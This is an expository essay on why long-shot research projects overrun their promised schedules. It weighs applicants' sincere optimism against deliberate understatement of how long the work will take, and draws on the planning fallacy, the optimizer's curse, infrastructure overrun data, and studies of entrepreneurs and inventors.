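# Optimism and Strategic Misrepresentation in the Schedules of Long-Shot Research Proposals

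## What are the two claims about schedules in research proposals?

Researchers who apply for grants usually say when they expect a result, and ambitious projects usually finish later than that. One explanation is that the people who lead these projects sincerely believe in schedules that are too short. Another is that they know the schedules are too short but submit them because they win grants. A funder who wants realistic dates needs to know which explanation is correct, because better forecasting methods help applicants who are sincerely optimistic but do little about those who are withholding a more realistic estimate.

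Suppose an applicant asks a foundation to fund research on a new way to detect whether an advanced AI system is deceiving the people who run it. The applicant estimates a one-in-ten chance of success and promises a result in four years. This is a long-shot project, which has a small chance of success but a large payoff if it succeeds.

The four-year schedule has a precedent. In July 2023 the AI company OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to make AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), described the goal as very ambitious and not guaranteed. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, explained the number in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted a goal that was ambitious, felt achievable, and would still deliver something usable if AI progressed very fast. Feeling achievable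 is a kind of forecast, but ambition and usefulness are reasons to want a date however long the work really takes. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, so nobody can now compare the four years with an actual duration.

### Why the date matters to the funder

Dates matter so much in AI safety because of Leike's concern about fast progress. A safety method that arrives after companies have deployed the systems it was meant for may be worth little. To illustrate the foundation's choice with invented numbers, suppose a working detector is worth 100 units if it arrives within six years and 10 if it arrives later. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the project promising a detector in four years has an expected value of 10. A duller project with an even chance of producing something worth 10 units next year has an expected value of 5, so the foundation picks the long shot.

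If the long shot takes eight years, its expected value falls to 1, and the foundation should have picked the duller project. The loss also comes all at once, when the project misses the six-year deadline. A project that runs 40 percent over its four-year schedule still meets the deadline and loses nothing, while one that runs 60 percent over loses nine-tenths of its value. Without a deadline, the same delay would be annoying and add some salary costs.

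The promised schedule is the time to completion stated in the proposal. The private estimate is how long the applicant believes the work will take, and the actual duration is how long it takes. The foundation sees the promised schedule when it reads the proposal, learns the actual duration years later, and normally never sees the private estimate. For a long shot, all three have to mean "time to a result, if there is one", because most such projects fail and a project that never finishes has no actual duration.

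### The two arguments

The first claim is about who ends up in charge. This process, the selection of optimists, runs as follows:

1. People who might take on a given long shot differ in their private estimates of how long it would take.
2. The project looks more worthwhile to someone who expects a result soon, so people with short private estimates are likelier to start it and lead it.
3. Much of the difference between their estimates is error, and not knowledge of a faster route.
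4. So the people who lead long shots hold private estimates that are too short on average, even if researchers in general do not.

The argument depends most on premise 3. If people with short estimates had better ideas or worked faster, the filter in premise 2 would select fast projects, and nobody would be late because of it. The argument should also apply more strongly to longer shots. Many people with realistic expectations will start a safe project, but when a realistic estimate makes a project look like a poor use of a career, those who still start it are mostly people who see it more favourably.

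The second claim is about what applicants write down:

1. Funders favour shorter schedules when proposals otherwise look alike.
2. Applicants know this, and funders cannot see private estimates.
3. Breaking a promised date costs an applicant little once the money has arrived.
4. Applicants can therefore gain by promising less time than they think they need, and enough of them do so to matter.
5. So promised schedules are shorter, on average, than private estimates.

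The term "strategic misrepresentation" comes from research on large construction projects. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, defines it as deliberately and systematically distorting information for strategic purposes, and calls it lying. In a proposal, it means knowingly promising a shorter schedule than one's private estimate in order to win money. Shading is the gap between the promised schedule and the private estimate.

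*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) traces the motive for strategic misrepresentation to a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. Competition for scarce funds gives the agent a reason to understate costs and risks, and diffuse responsibility makes it hard to blame anyone afterwards. Research grants share some of these features. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) argues that low success rates give applicants strong incentives to cut corners, and that many violations go unnoticed because funders put more effort into reviewing proposals than into evaluating finished projects. The argument concerns research integrity in general, not schedules, and the paper warns that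 almost all the evidence comes from surveys of convenience samples.

Premise 4 needs its own evidence, because an applicant with an incentive to shade a schedule may still not do it. The applicant may dislike lying, want a second grant from the same foundation, or fear that reviewers will find a short schedule naive.

Both arguments also involve selection by funders. A foundation that prefers short schedules rewards applicants who deliberately understate the time they need as much as those who sincerely expect to finish early. In infrastructure, according to Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009), the projects that look best on paper win, and these tend to have the largest underestimates of cost. This can happen whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Proof that short schedules win grants would therefore support both claims and could not decide between them.

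### Splitting the overrun factor

The overrun factor is the actual duration divided by the promised duration, so a factor of 2 means that the project took twice as long as promised. Putting the private estimate in the middle splits it into two parts:

actual / promised = (actual / believed) × (believed / promised)

The first ratio on the right measures sincere error, and the second measures shading. For example, two applicants might both promise four years and both need ten.

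| | Promised | Believed | Actual | Sincere error | Shading | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 4 years | 5 years | 10 years | 2.00 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Applicant B | 4 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.5 |

The two applicants look identical to the foundation, but applicant A mostly misjudged the work, while applicant B mostly misled the foundation. Because the parts of each overrun multiply, logarithms give a fair way to divide it. By this measure, sincere error makes up about 76 percent of applicant A's overrun and about 24 percent of applicant B's.

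The Sydney Opera House is a rare real case of such a split, though in money rather than time. It cost 102 million Australian dollars against a published budget of 7 million, a factor of about 14.6. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote Kim Utzon, the architect's son, who said that politicians had published a budget one-eighth of the real one. If so, shading contributed a factor of 8, and everything that went wrong afterwards a factor of about 1.8. Utzon was defending his father, so his one-eighth figure deserves some caution.

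Optimism means that sincere private estimates are too short on average. A single sincere estimate that proves too short does not establish optimism, because the project may just have had bad luck. An average over funded projects does not establish it either, because of the winner's curse. An option chosen for its favourable estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased overall.

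### The planning fallacy

Psychologists have good evidence that sincere estimates of how long a project will take tend to be too short. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, named this tendency the planning fallacy and observed that scientists and writers are notorious for it, even after long experience of missing their own schedules. They attributed it to the kind of information people use. A planner can think through the steps of the project at hand, which they called the internal approach, or ask how long similar projects took, which they called the external approach. Later work calls these the inside view and the outside view.

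The inside view fails partly because small risks add up. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if a plan faces ten independent risks of 10 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 65 percent. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people who sense this and add slack usually add too little, because the original plan still anchors their new estimate.

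Kahneman later told a story about his own mistake, which Flyvbjerg retells, that shows the two views side by side. Members of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel each wrote down separately how long the work would take, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, more than three times the longest estimate. Nobody was using the estimates to bid for money, so the miss looks like sincere error.

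For measurements, the classic source is Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In their first study they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked for a realistic submission date, plus one for the case where everything went as well as possible and one for the case where everything went as badly as possible. The 33 students who finished while the researchers were keeping records had given these average figures:

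- best case: 27.4 days
- realistic estimate: 33.9 days
- worst case: 48.6 days
- actual time: 55.5 days

Fewer than a third of the students met their realistic date, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date.

If the students had promised a funder their best-case dates, the average overrun factor would have been about 2.0, the product of 1.64 from sincere error (55.5 / 33.9) and 1.24 from shading (33.9 / 27.4). Presenting a best case as a plan is shading if the applicant privately expects to take longer, though it may not feel like lying.

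In a second study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether students were only trying to look good by telling some participants that the researchers would check their predictions against the results. These participants' estimates were just as short as everyone else's. A fourth study randomly assigned 123 students to different instructions before they predicted when they would finish a computer exercise. Students with no special instruction predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Those who had to connect their own past record to the new task predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, but the errors now included both overestimates and underestimates. These were small tasks with no grant at stake, so the studies show that sincere error exists but not how large it is in a research programme lasting years.

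### A shared bias is not a selected one

The planning fallacy does not prove the first claim. Buehler and colleagues say that they were looking for processes common to most people, not for differences between optimists and others. If every researcher underestimates by a factor of 1.6, the leaders of long shots underestimate by the same factor as the people who turned those projects down, so selection has added nothing to the error. The foundation could multiply every private estimate by 1.6 and its ranking of projects by speed would stay the same.

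Selection can also produce late projects when researchers share no bias. Suppose a long-shot project would take ten years. A third of the researchers in the field habitually halve such figures and expect five years, a third expect ten, and a third habitually double them and expect twenty. The geometric mean of their estimates is ten years, which is correct. But if the result is worth having only within six years, only the first group will apply, and every applicant will underestimate the time by a factor of 2. A survey of the whole field would find no optimism on average, even though every proposal the foundation received was optimistic.

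The thesis study also gives a reason for caution about this argument. Realistic estimates and actual times correlated at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. Short estimates were partly a sign that theses were nearer to completion. According to premise 3 of the first argument, this is much less true of long shots. That is plausible, since nobody has done the work before, but the thesis data cannot show it.

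### What evidence would count

A good test of whether optimists are more likely to take on projects is to compare people who took on a project with equally informed people who considered it and declined. A researcher would ask both groups in confidence how long the project would take, then compare their estimates with the actual time. If the claim is right, those who went ahead will give shorter estimates and make larger errors. The claim fails if the two groups give similar answers, or if the leaders' estimates are shorter only because they chose faster projects. Finding that project leaders are generally cheerful would be weak support, because cheerful people may still plan realistically.

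The direct evidence for strategic misrepresentation is a private estimate that differs from the promised schedule, such as one in an internal work plan or a confidential answer given in the same month as the proposal. If private estimates match the promised schedules, the claim fails, even if the projects run very late.

Indirect evidence is easier to find but harder to interpret. Flyvbjerg argues in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that honest error and optimism cannot be the main cause of cost overruns in infrastructure, because professionals would have learned from their mistakes, yet overruns did not shrink over 70 years. But Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, in an exchange that Flyvbjerg recounts, disputed that experts can be relied on to learn. The students in Buehler's experiments blamed their late work on one-off causes, which makes it hard to learn from the delays. Selection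 also weakens Flyvbjerg's argument, since a forecaster who becomes realistic may stop winning projects.

Comparing stronger with weaker competition looks more promising. Railways typically compete for discretionary grants, while road funding tends to come in blocks, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that cost overruns are about twice as large for rail as for roads. People involved in the projects named deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause of wrong traffic figures in 25 percent of rail projects and in none of the road projects. But roads are also more common, so rail and road planners differ in how many chances they have to learn as well as in how much they compete for money.

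Even a clean experiment on incentives could not fully separate optimism from misrepresentation. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* presents a theory in which people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, so they make their own beliefs more optimistic. It cites experiments in which paying for accurate predictions reduced the bias and rewarding fast completion increased it. If incentives can shift sincere beliefs in this way, then schedules that shorten under competition do not prove that anyone lied. Proving that would require a record of what applicants privately believed.

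## How can choosing among honest estimates produce late projects?

Funded projects can run late even if no applicant is optimistic or dishonest. An honest estimate may be short because the project is quick or because the applicant mistakenly underestimated the time it needs. A funder who favours short estimates selects both kinds of project, so the chosen projects tend to take longer than their applicants expected.

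### Ten honest applicants

Suppose ten teams apply to the foundation with different projects, each of which would really take 10 years. The teams don't know this, so each makes an honest estimate and promises exactly that. The estimates scatter around 10 years with a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms, which puts about two-thirds of them between 6.7 and 14.9 years. An estimate is as likely to be too long as too short, and the geometric mean is 10 years. The ordinary average is 10.8 years, so on average the teams are slightly cautious, if anything.

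The foundation picks the shortest estimate. On average, the lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning promise is typically

10 × e^(−0.4 × 1.54) ≈ 5.4 years

The project then takes 10 years, an overrun factor of about 1.85. The foundation would avoid a late project only if all ten teams had overestimated, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

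Both more applicants and more uncertainty make the problem worse. The table gives the geometric mean of the winning promised duration when every project actually takes 10 years.

| Applicants | Scatter of 0.4 | Scatter of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

Going from ten applicants to 100 cuts the winning promise to 3.7 years. Keeping ten applicants but doubling the scatter in their estimates cuts it to 2.9 years, so in this example doubling the scatter shortens the promise more than a tenfold increase in applicants does. Long-shot projects are plausibly closer to the right-hand column, because nobody has done the work before.

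All ten projects are equally slow, so the foundation loses nothing by picking this one over the other nine, but it does lose if it picks this one over a better project outside the pool. In the earlier detector example, the promised 5.4 years is within the six-year deadline, so the foundation values the long shot at 10 and prefers it to the duller project worth 5. The work actually takes 10 years, so the long shot is worth only 1.

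The whole overrun in this example counts as sincere error, because the winning team believed its own promise. A foundation that measured only the winner would probably attribute the overrun to optimism. The nine losing estimates, whose geometric mean is typically 10.7 years, would correct that impression, but nobody carries out the losing projects, so nobody checks those estimates. Antler and Bachi (2024) point out in *Naive Calibration* that honest estimates look biased when an organisation's records cover only the projects it chose.

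This differs from selecting optimists. A habitual optimist who wins with a short estimate will underestimate the next project too. In the ten-applicant example, the winning team's error is specific to one estimate, so the team would be no more likely than any other to underestimate a second project. In principle, a funder could therefore tell the two effects apart by asking winners to estimate projects they have no stake in.

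### The optimizer's curse

The example is a special case of a result in decision theory. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the option's true value on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

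The name adapts the "winner's curse" from auctions, where the highest of several bidders for the same item has usually overestimated its value. Smith and Winkler's version requires only one person ranking options by imperfect estimates.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line. Write V for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value. "Chosen" is the option with the highest estimate, and "best" is the option with the highest true value:

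V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The first inequality holds because the best option has the highest true value, and the second holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate. The estimates don't affect which option is best, so the best option's estimate is right on average and the last expression averages zero. The first expression, the decision maker's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever errors can lead to the wrong choice.

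The proof does not require normal distributions, equally good options or independent errors. For schedules, an option's value is its speed, which one can measure as minus the logarithm of its duration. Disappointment is then the logarithm of the overrun factor.

### First-of-a-kind projects

Twenty years earlier, economists had applied the same idea to late and costly engineering projects. Quirk and Terasawa (1986), in *Sample Selection and Cost Underestimation Bias in Pioneer Projects*, began by noting that cost overruns were almost as common and almost as large in many privately financed projects as in defence contracts, particularly in "pioneer" projects, the first of their kind. This was puzzling because the usual explanation for the huge defence overruns was that contractors had little incentive to keep costs down.

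Quirk and Terasawa considered a profit-seeking company with no conflicts of interest and an unbiased way of estimating costs. The company uses its estimates to reject or abandon projects that look too expensive, including some whose costs it has overestimated, and it never learns what those would have cost. The projects it completes are therefore the ones most likely to overrun. An auditor comparing estimates with final costs would wrongly conclude that the company's method was biased.

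This result depends on a monotonicity condition, meaning that one quantity always moves in the same direction as another. Under a stronger version of the condition, riskier projects have larger overruns. The ten-applicant example fits this pattern, since doubling the scatter raises the overrun factor from 1.85 to 3.4. Long-shot research is like pioneer engineering in that the technology is uncertain in both.

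Honest estimates can also be too low even without selection. *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1984), an earlier version of Quirk and Terasawa's paper, found that bottom-up estimation, the most accurate method then available, had a built-in underestimate because it leaves out the value of information. Adding up task estimates can also produce too low a total. In *Time Predictions* (2018), Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an information technology project with 443 tasks. Its planners overestimated 215 tasks and underestimated only 196, yet the project took 3,130 hours instead of the predicted 2,723, an overrun of 15 percent. If a 30-hour task takes ten times as long as predicted, it adds 270 hours, while finishing it in a tenth of the time saves only 27. A planner who honestly gives the most likely time for every task will therefore promise too short a total.

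### When estimates only influence the choice

Most funders weigh the quality of the idea, the team and the budget as well as the schedule, and some decisions depend on luck. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, modelled selection that depends only partly on the estimate, in response to Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors would scatter around zero.

Each project in the model has a true payoff X, which nobody sees until the project is finished. The decision maker sees a forecast Y, which depends on X and on random error. The forecasts are unbiased across all candidates, so the average error, E(Y − X), is 0. A project goes ahead if its score Z is at least 0. Z rises with Y − c, where c is the approval cutoff, and also depends on unrelated influences. Raising c makes approval harder.

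For a schedule, let X be minus the logarithm of the actual duration and Y minus the logarithm of the promised duration. Then Y − X is the logarithm of the overrun factor, and it is positive when the project is late. Three of the paper's propositions matter here:

- **Proposition 1:** E(Y − X | Z ≥ 0) > 0. Among approved projects, forecasts are too favourable on average. In schedule terms, the approved projects run late.
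- **Proposition 2:** E(Y − X | Z ≥ 0) rises as c rises. A funder who reacts to delays by insisting on shorter promises will see larger overrun factors.
- **Proposition 4:** E(X | Z ≥ 0) ≥ E(X), provided that better projects tend to get better forecasts. Approved projects are at least as good on average as projects picked at random, and this advantage grows as c rises.

To prove the first two, Eliasson and Fosgerau hold a project's true payoff fixed. The project can then clear the cutoff only if its forecast error is large enough, so the average error is higher among approved projects than among all projects. Raising the cutoff raises the error a project needs to clear it.

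This reasoning overlooks that selection also changes the mix of approved projects, and truly better projects need less luck to get through. Proposition 1 therefore needs a stronger assumption than the paper makes, that forecasts are right on average at every level of true payoff, as in Smith and Winkler's theorem. A forecaster who had already pulled each estimate towards the average by exactly the right amount would satisfy the paper's weaker assumption, but projects chosen on those forecasts would not run late on average. The claims about raising the cutoff hold if payoffs and errors are both normally distributed, but not in every case. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, a very high cutoff admits mostly those, and the bias shrinks again.

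### How large the effect could be

Eliasson and Fosgerau then tested the size of the effect on real proposals. Sweden had shortlisted 461 road and rail investments for its 2010–2021 transport plan, each with an estimated benefit and cost. The simulation ran as follows:

1. Treat the listed benefits and costs as the truth.
2. Generate a forecast of each by multiplying it by a random error, set so that the forecast ratio of benefit to cost is right on average.
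3. Approve the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratios.
4. Compare their forecasts with the truth.

Eliasson and Fosgerau repeated this 20 times at each error level, from a standard deviation of 0 to 0.5. At an error level of 0.3, the approved projects cost about 15 percent more than forecast, and their forecast benefits were about 15 percent too high. At 0.5, both figures rose to around 30 percent.

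To test the effect of stronger competition, they used ten copies of the list, for a total of 4,610 candidates, and set the error level at 0.4. When only 10 percent of the candidates were approved, costs ran almost 40 percent over forecast and forecast benefits were almost 30 percent too high. The bias grew rapidly as the approval rate fell below 10 percent. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies of transport projects ranged from 0 to 50 percent, so selection alone could account for overruns of the usual size.

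Selection is therefore a serious candidate explanation, but the simulation's error levels are assumptions. Nobody has a set of forecasts and outcomes that includes the rejected projects, so Eliasson and Fosgerau could not measure how noisy real forecasts are. The listed benefits and costs were also forecasts, so some of the differences between projects on the list are probably errors. If the real projects were more alike, the simulation would understate the bias.

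Later Swedish data fit the theory fairly well. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) found that estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average between a project's first appearance in a national plan and the point when it was ready for construction. Among 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost exceeded the estimate at the formal go-ahead by only 4 percent on average and 1 percent at the median. Sweden rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so in practice it chooses what to build based on the early estimates, which are the ones that turn out too low.

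Other causes would produce a similar pattern. Planners add features to a project once its place is secure, and outside promoters have the most to gain from a low initial estimate. The increases were also very uneven, at 20 percent or less for half of the projects. Eliasson doubts that anyone can work out how much of the total increase is due to selection, optimism or misrepresentation.

The evidence closest to schedules comes from software development. Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, had professionals estimate how much work a set of programming tasks would take and then do the tasks. Selection bias could explain much of the overrun in both the experiment and a statistical model. Field data were consistent with a large effect but had other possible explanations. Few software providers were aware of the problem.

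Choosing the lowest bid can also favor companies that know less about the job. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a study in which 35 software companies bid for the same project. The 17 that had taken part in a preliminary study of the work bid 70 percent more on average than the others, so a client who took the lowest bid would probably have hired a company that had not looked closely at the work.

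### What weakens the effect

Choosing among honest estimates can make projects late only if the estimates influence the choice. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with ten house painters whose time estimates are honest and unbiased. A customer who hires the cheapest competent painter has more reason to expect a late job than an early one, because the low price probably reflects a low estimate of the time. A customer who hires the best painter regardless of price has no such reason. If grant reviewers ignored promised dates, and nothing else they valued depended on those dates, the winner's curse could not make research projects late.

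Eliasson and Fosgerau acknowledge that some studies found little or no link between the benefit-cost ratios of infrastructure projects and which ones governments approved. They reply that forecast cost nearly always matters because money is scarce, and that informal estimates rule out many ideas before anyone writes a formal appraisal. Research teams may similarly drop ideas that look slow when choosing which to propose, so the shortlist can be subject to a winner's curse before a funder sees it.

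Errors that all applicants share do not add to the curse. If ten teams make the same mistaken assumption about when a new instrument will be available, all ten promised dates shift by the same amount and the same team wins. The winning project may still be late, but because of the shared mistake rather than the selection.

The effect also weakens when projects truly differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and found that disappointment shrank as the gaps widened. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that had exaggerated how fast this happens. When the gap is one standard deviation of the estimates, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first published. The table converts the corrected results into schedules with a scatter of 0.4.

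| True durations of the three projects | Chance of picking the fastest | Typical overrun factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10 years | no fastest project | 1.40 |
| 6.7, 10 and 14.9 years | 73% | 1.24 |
| 4.5, 10 and 22.3 years | 92% | 1.09 |
| 3.0, 10 and 33.2 years | 98% | 1.03 |

Differences between projects therefore protect the funder only if they are large compared with the errors in the estimates. For long shots, those errors may be large too.

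Estimates are still useful for choosing projects. Suppose the true durations of the ten projects in the opening example vary as much as the teams' errors, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for each. The shortest estimate is then typically 4.2 years, and that project takes about 6.5 years, or 1.5 times as long as estimated. A project picked at random would typically take 10 years, so about half of the chosen project's apparent advantage, measured in logarithms, is real. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation, too, the approved projects had a much higher average benefit-cost ratio than the full list, even with very noisy forecasts.

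An extremely short estimate can be correct. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a trial in which seven companies bid for the same software project and then each carried it out. One company's time estimate was only 18 percent of the median. To the researchers' surprise, that company was the most competent of the seven and finished on time, with good quality and within its predicted hours.

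## Are the people who lead long-shot projects unusually optimistic?

If researchers who privately expect a project to finish quickly are more likely to propose it, proposals can be too optimistic before any funder chooses among them.

Suppose many researchers consider the same long shot, which would take any of them 10 years. Their private estimates centre on 10 years with the same scatter as in the ten-applicant example, a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms. Each of them starts the project only if they believe it will take less than 7 years. The share who start is the part of a normal distribution below that cutoff:

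Φ(ln(7/10) / 0.4) = Φ(−0.89) ≈ 0.19

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, counted in standard deviations from the mean. People in the lowest 19 percent are on average 1.44 standard deviations below the mean, so the typical estimate of those who start is

10 × e^(−0.4 × 1.44) ≈ 5.6 years

They all need 10 years, so the typical overrun factor is about 1.8. That is close to the 1.85 that the foundation got by picking the shortest of ten honest estimates. A foundation can avoid the winner's curse by ignoring promised dates, but that wouldn't help in this example. Even if it chose proposals at random, the factor would still be about 1.8, because everyone with a realistic estimate dropped out before applying.

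The size of the effect depends on the cutoff.

| Researchers start if they expect less than | Share who start | Typical estimate of those who start | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 84% | 8.9 years | 1.12 |
| 10 years | 50% | 7.3 years | 1.38 |
| 7 years | 19% | 5.6 years | 1.78 |
| 5 years | 4% | 4.3 years | 2.35 |

With a 15-year cutoff, most people who consider the project start it, and those who start it are, as a group, nearly realistic. Cutoffs are plausibly stricter for long shots, so people with realistic estimates are more likely to turn them down.

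Selection favors optimists strongly only if people's time estimates decide whether they start, and some people start for other reasons. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) reviewed evidence that many business founders accept lower earnings in return for independence and control, and researchers may likewise pursue a question because they love it. Suppose a fifth of the researchers in the example would start whatever their estimate, while the rest keep the 7-year cutoff. The typical estimate among those who start then rises to 7.8 years, and the overrun factor falls to about 1.3.

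The economist Eric Van den Steen made the general argument in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004). People begin with different beliefs about which actions will work, and each person picks the one that seems most likely to succeed. They are more likely to pick an action whose chances they overestimated than one whose chances they underestimated, so they tend to be too optimistic about whatever they are doing, even if they reason well. A researcher who picks the quickest-looking of ten equally slow ideas is in the same position as the foundation with ten applicants, and will typically settle on an idea that seems to need 5.4 years.

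In Van den Steen's model, the same process leads people to credit their own choices for success and blame outside causes for failure. They also overestimate how precise their estimates are and how much control they have. A project leader who thinks this way could miss several deadlines without concluding that the original estimate was wrong.

### Habits and one-time mistakes

A cutoff of 7 years admits both people who underestimate nearly everything and people who are normally realistic but misjudged this project. The two groups look the same at the start, since both expect to finish in about 5.6 years.

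A leader who made a one-time mistake and a habitual optimist give different estimates once the work is under way. Suppose that after three years the team has learned enough for a realistic person to see that seven more are needed. The first leader corrects the mistake and tells the foundation to expect seven more years. The habitual optimist underestimates the remaining time by the same proportion as before and expects 3.9 more. Three years later, when four years of work remain, the optimist expects 2.2. The optimist has sincerely revised the expected total from 5.6 years to 6.9 and then to 8.2.

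The foundation can use a revised schedule from the first leader as it stands, but it would have to lengthen every revised schedule from the second, as well as the one in the second leader's next proposal.

Many studies of confident people cannot distinguish these cases. Hogarth and Karelaia showed why in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, using a model of people deciding whether to start a business. A business succeeds only if its founder's skill exceeds a threshold. Would-be founders do not know their own skill, but their estimates of it are right on average. They start a business if their estimate implies a positive expected payoff.

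Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 groups of 100 would-be founders for each version of the model. In the toughest market, only the most skilled 16 percent could succeed. Even when estimated and actual skill correlated at 0.9, 8 percent of entrants failed. Those who failed had overestimated their skill by 0.9 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.1 for those who succeeded. In an easy market, where more than two-thirds of people had enough skill, successful founders with poor information about themselves underestimated their skill.

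Hogarth and Karelaia then assumed that the whole population was underconfident, by as much as 0.9 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, 22 percent of entrants to the toughest market still failed, and most entrants still overestimated themselves. A survey of people who have taken on something difficult will therefore tend to show overconfidence, whether or not those people are generally overconfident.

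### Founders of businesses

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg reported the best-known survey of this kind in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). In 1985 they asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm, to rate their business's odds of success from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. They also asked about the odds of "any business like yours".

| | Own business | Any similar business |
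|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Owners giving odds of 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Owners giving odds of 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Earlier studies had found that between 50 and 71 percent of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. Comparing the owners' estimates with those figures exaggerates their error, because an owner who sells a healthy business has not failed. Hogarth and Karelaia cite later research in which about half of firms closed within four years and their owners judged about two-thirds of those closures unsuccessful. This implies a failure rate of about a third, so the owners were roughly right about similar businesses and too hopeful about their own. Kahneman and Tversky's two approaches to planning would lead to the same difference, since a question about similar businesses calls for the external approach.

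Well-prepared owners, such as those with relevant experience or a college education, should have had more reason for confidence. But Cooper and colleagues found that nine such characteristics together explained only 1 percent of the variation in the odds owners gave. The figure should have been higher if confident owners had mostly been people with real advantages.

The survey cannot show that optimism led these people to start businesses. The median owner had been in business for a year, and people often exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it, which psychologists call post-decisional bolstering. Cooper and colleagues thought this a likely explanation. They also had no answers from people who had considered starting a business and decided against it.

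An experiment by Camerer and Lovallo (1999) did include people who stayed out. As Åstebro and colleagues describe it, students at two American universities could enter a "market" in which their earnings depended on their rank among those who entered. The experimenters assigned ranks at random in one version and by scores on a trivia quiz in the other. Significantly more students entered when ranks depended on quiz scores, even though they correctly predicted that too many people would enter. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the students overrated their own skill relative to the competition.

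Hogarth and Karelaia dispute this. Students who have some idea that they are good at trivia have a reason to enter the quiz version that nobody has when ranks are random. Even if nobody is biased, more people should enter a market with few places when they have some information about their chances. A later study of 700 Chinese entrepreneurs and 200 other people, which Åstebro and colleagues also review, found that the entrepreneurs were keener to enter contests of skill but did not overrate their expected performance any more than the others did. The entrepreneurs may have entered because they liked competing.

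Trivia quizzes may also be a poor guide to long shots. Moore and Healy write in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that people facing difficult tasks overestimate how well they will do but mistakenly believe they are worse than others. In research, the first error would shorten people's private estimates of how long a project will take, and the second would discourage the same people from applying, because they would think their rivals were better qualified.

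### Optimism measured outside the project

To show that founders or research leaders are optimistic by lasting habit, a researcher has to measure their optimism about something other than their own ventures or projects. Åstebro and colleagues describe a study that compared how long people expected to live with actuarial tables and found that those who overestimated more were more likely to be entrepreneurs. Talking up a business they had already started would not explain why entrepreneurs overestimated how long they would live.

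Another study in the review used a British household survey from 1991 to 2008 to compare what employees expected to earn with what they then earned. Among those who later became self-employed, people who had been optimistic as employees earned less in self-employment than those who had been pessimistic. Their optimism therefore predated the switch. Because this comparison included only people who became self-employed, it cannot show that optimists were more likely to do so.

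Inventors are a closer match for people who lead long shots, because most of their projects fail and a few earn very large returns. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, followed 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. About 60 percent of those 75 lost money, so fewer than 3 percent of all the inventions made a profit. Six returned more than 1,400 percent, which helped bring the average return on the whole collection to 11.4 percent. That was better than a risk-free investment but worse than early-stage venture capital. An inventor who knew the odds exactly could still have thought the gamble worth taking, so the high failure rate alone does not show that inventors are optimistic.

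Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, studied Canadian inventors who had paid an advisory centre to assess their ideas. Of those the centre advised to stop, 29 percent kept spending money on the project and 51 percent kept spending time on it. Follow-up data showed that these further efforts produced little or nothing of value.

The researchers compared 820 inventors with 300 other Canadians. They used a general-knowledge test to measure whether people overestimated their own performance, and separately measured general optimism, the belief that good things will happen. The inventors scored higher on both, but only optimism predicted who would persist. After being advised to stop, optimists spent 166 percent more than pessimists. This suggests a lasting trait, since the advice should have corrected a one-time mistake.

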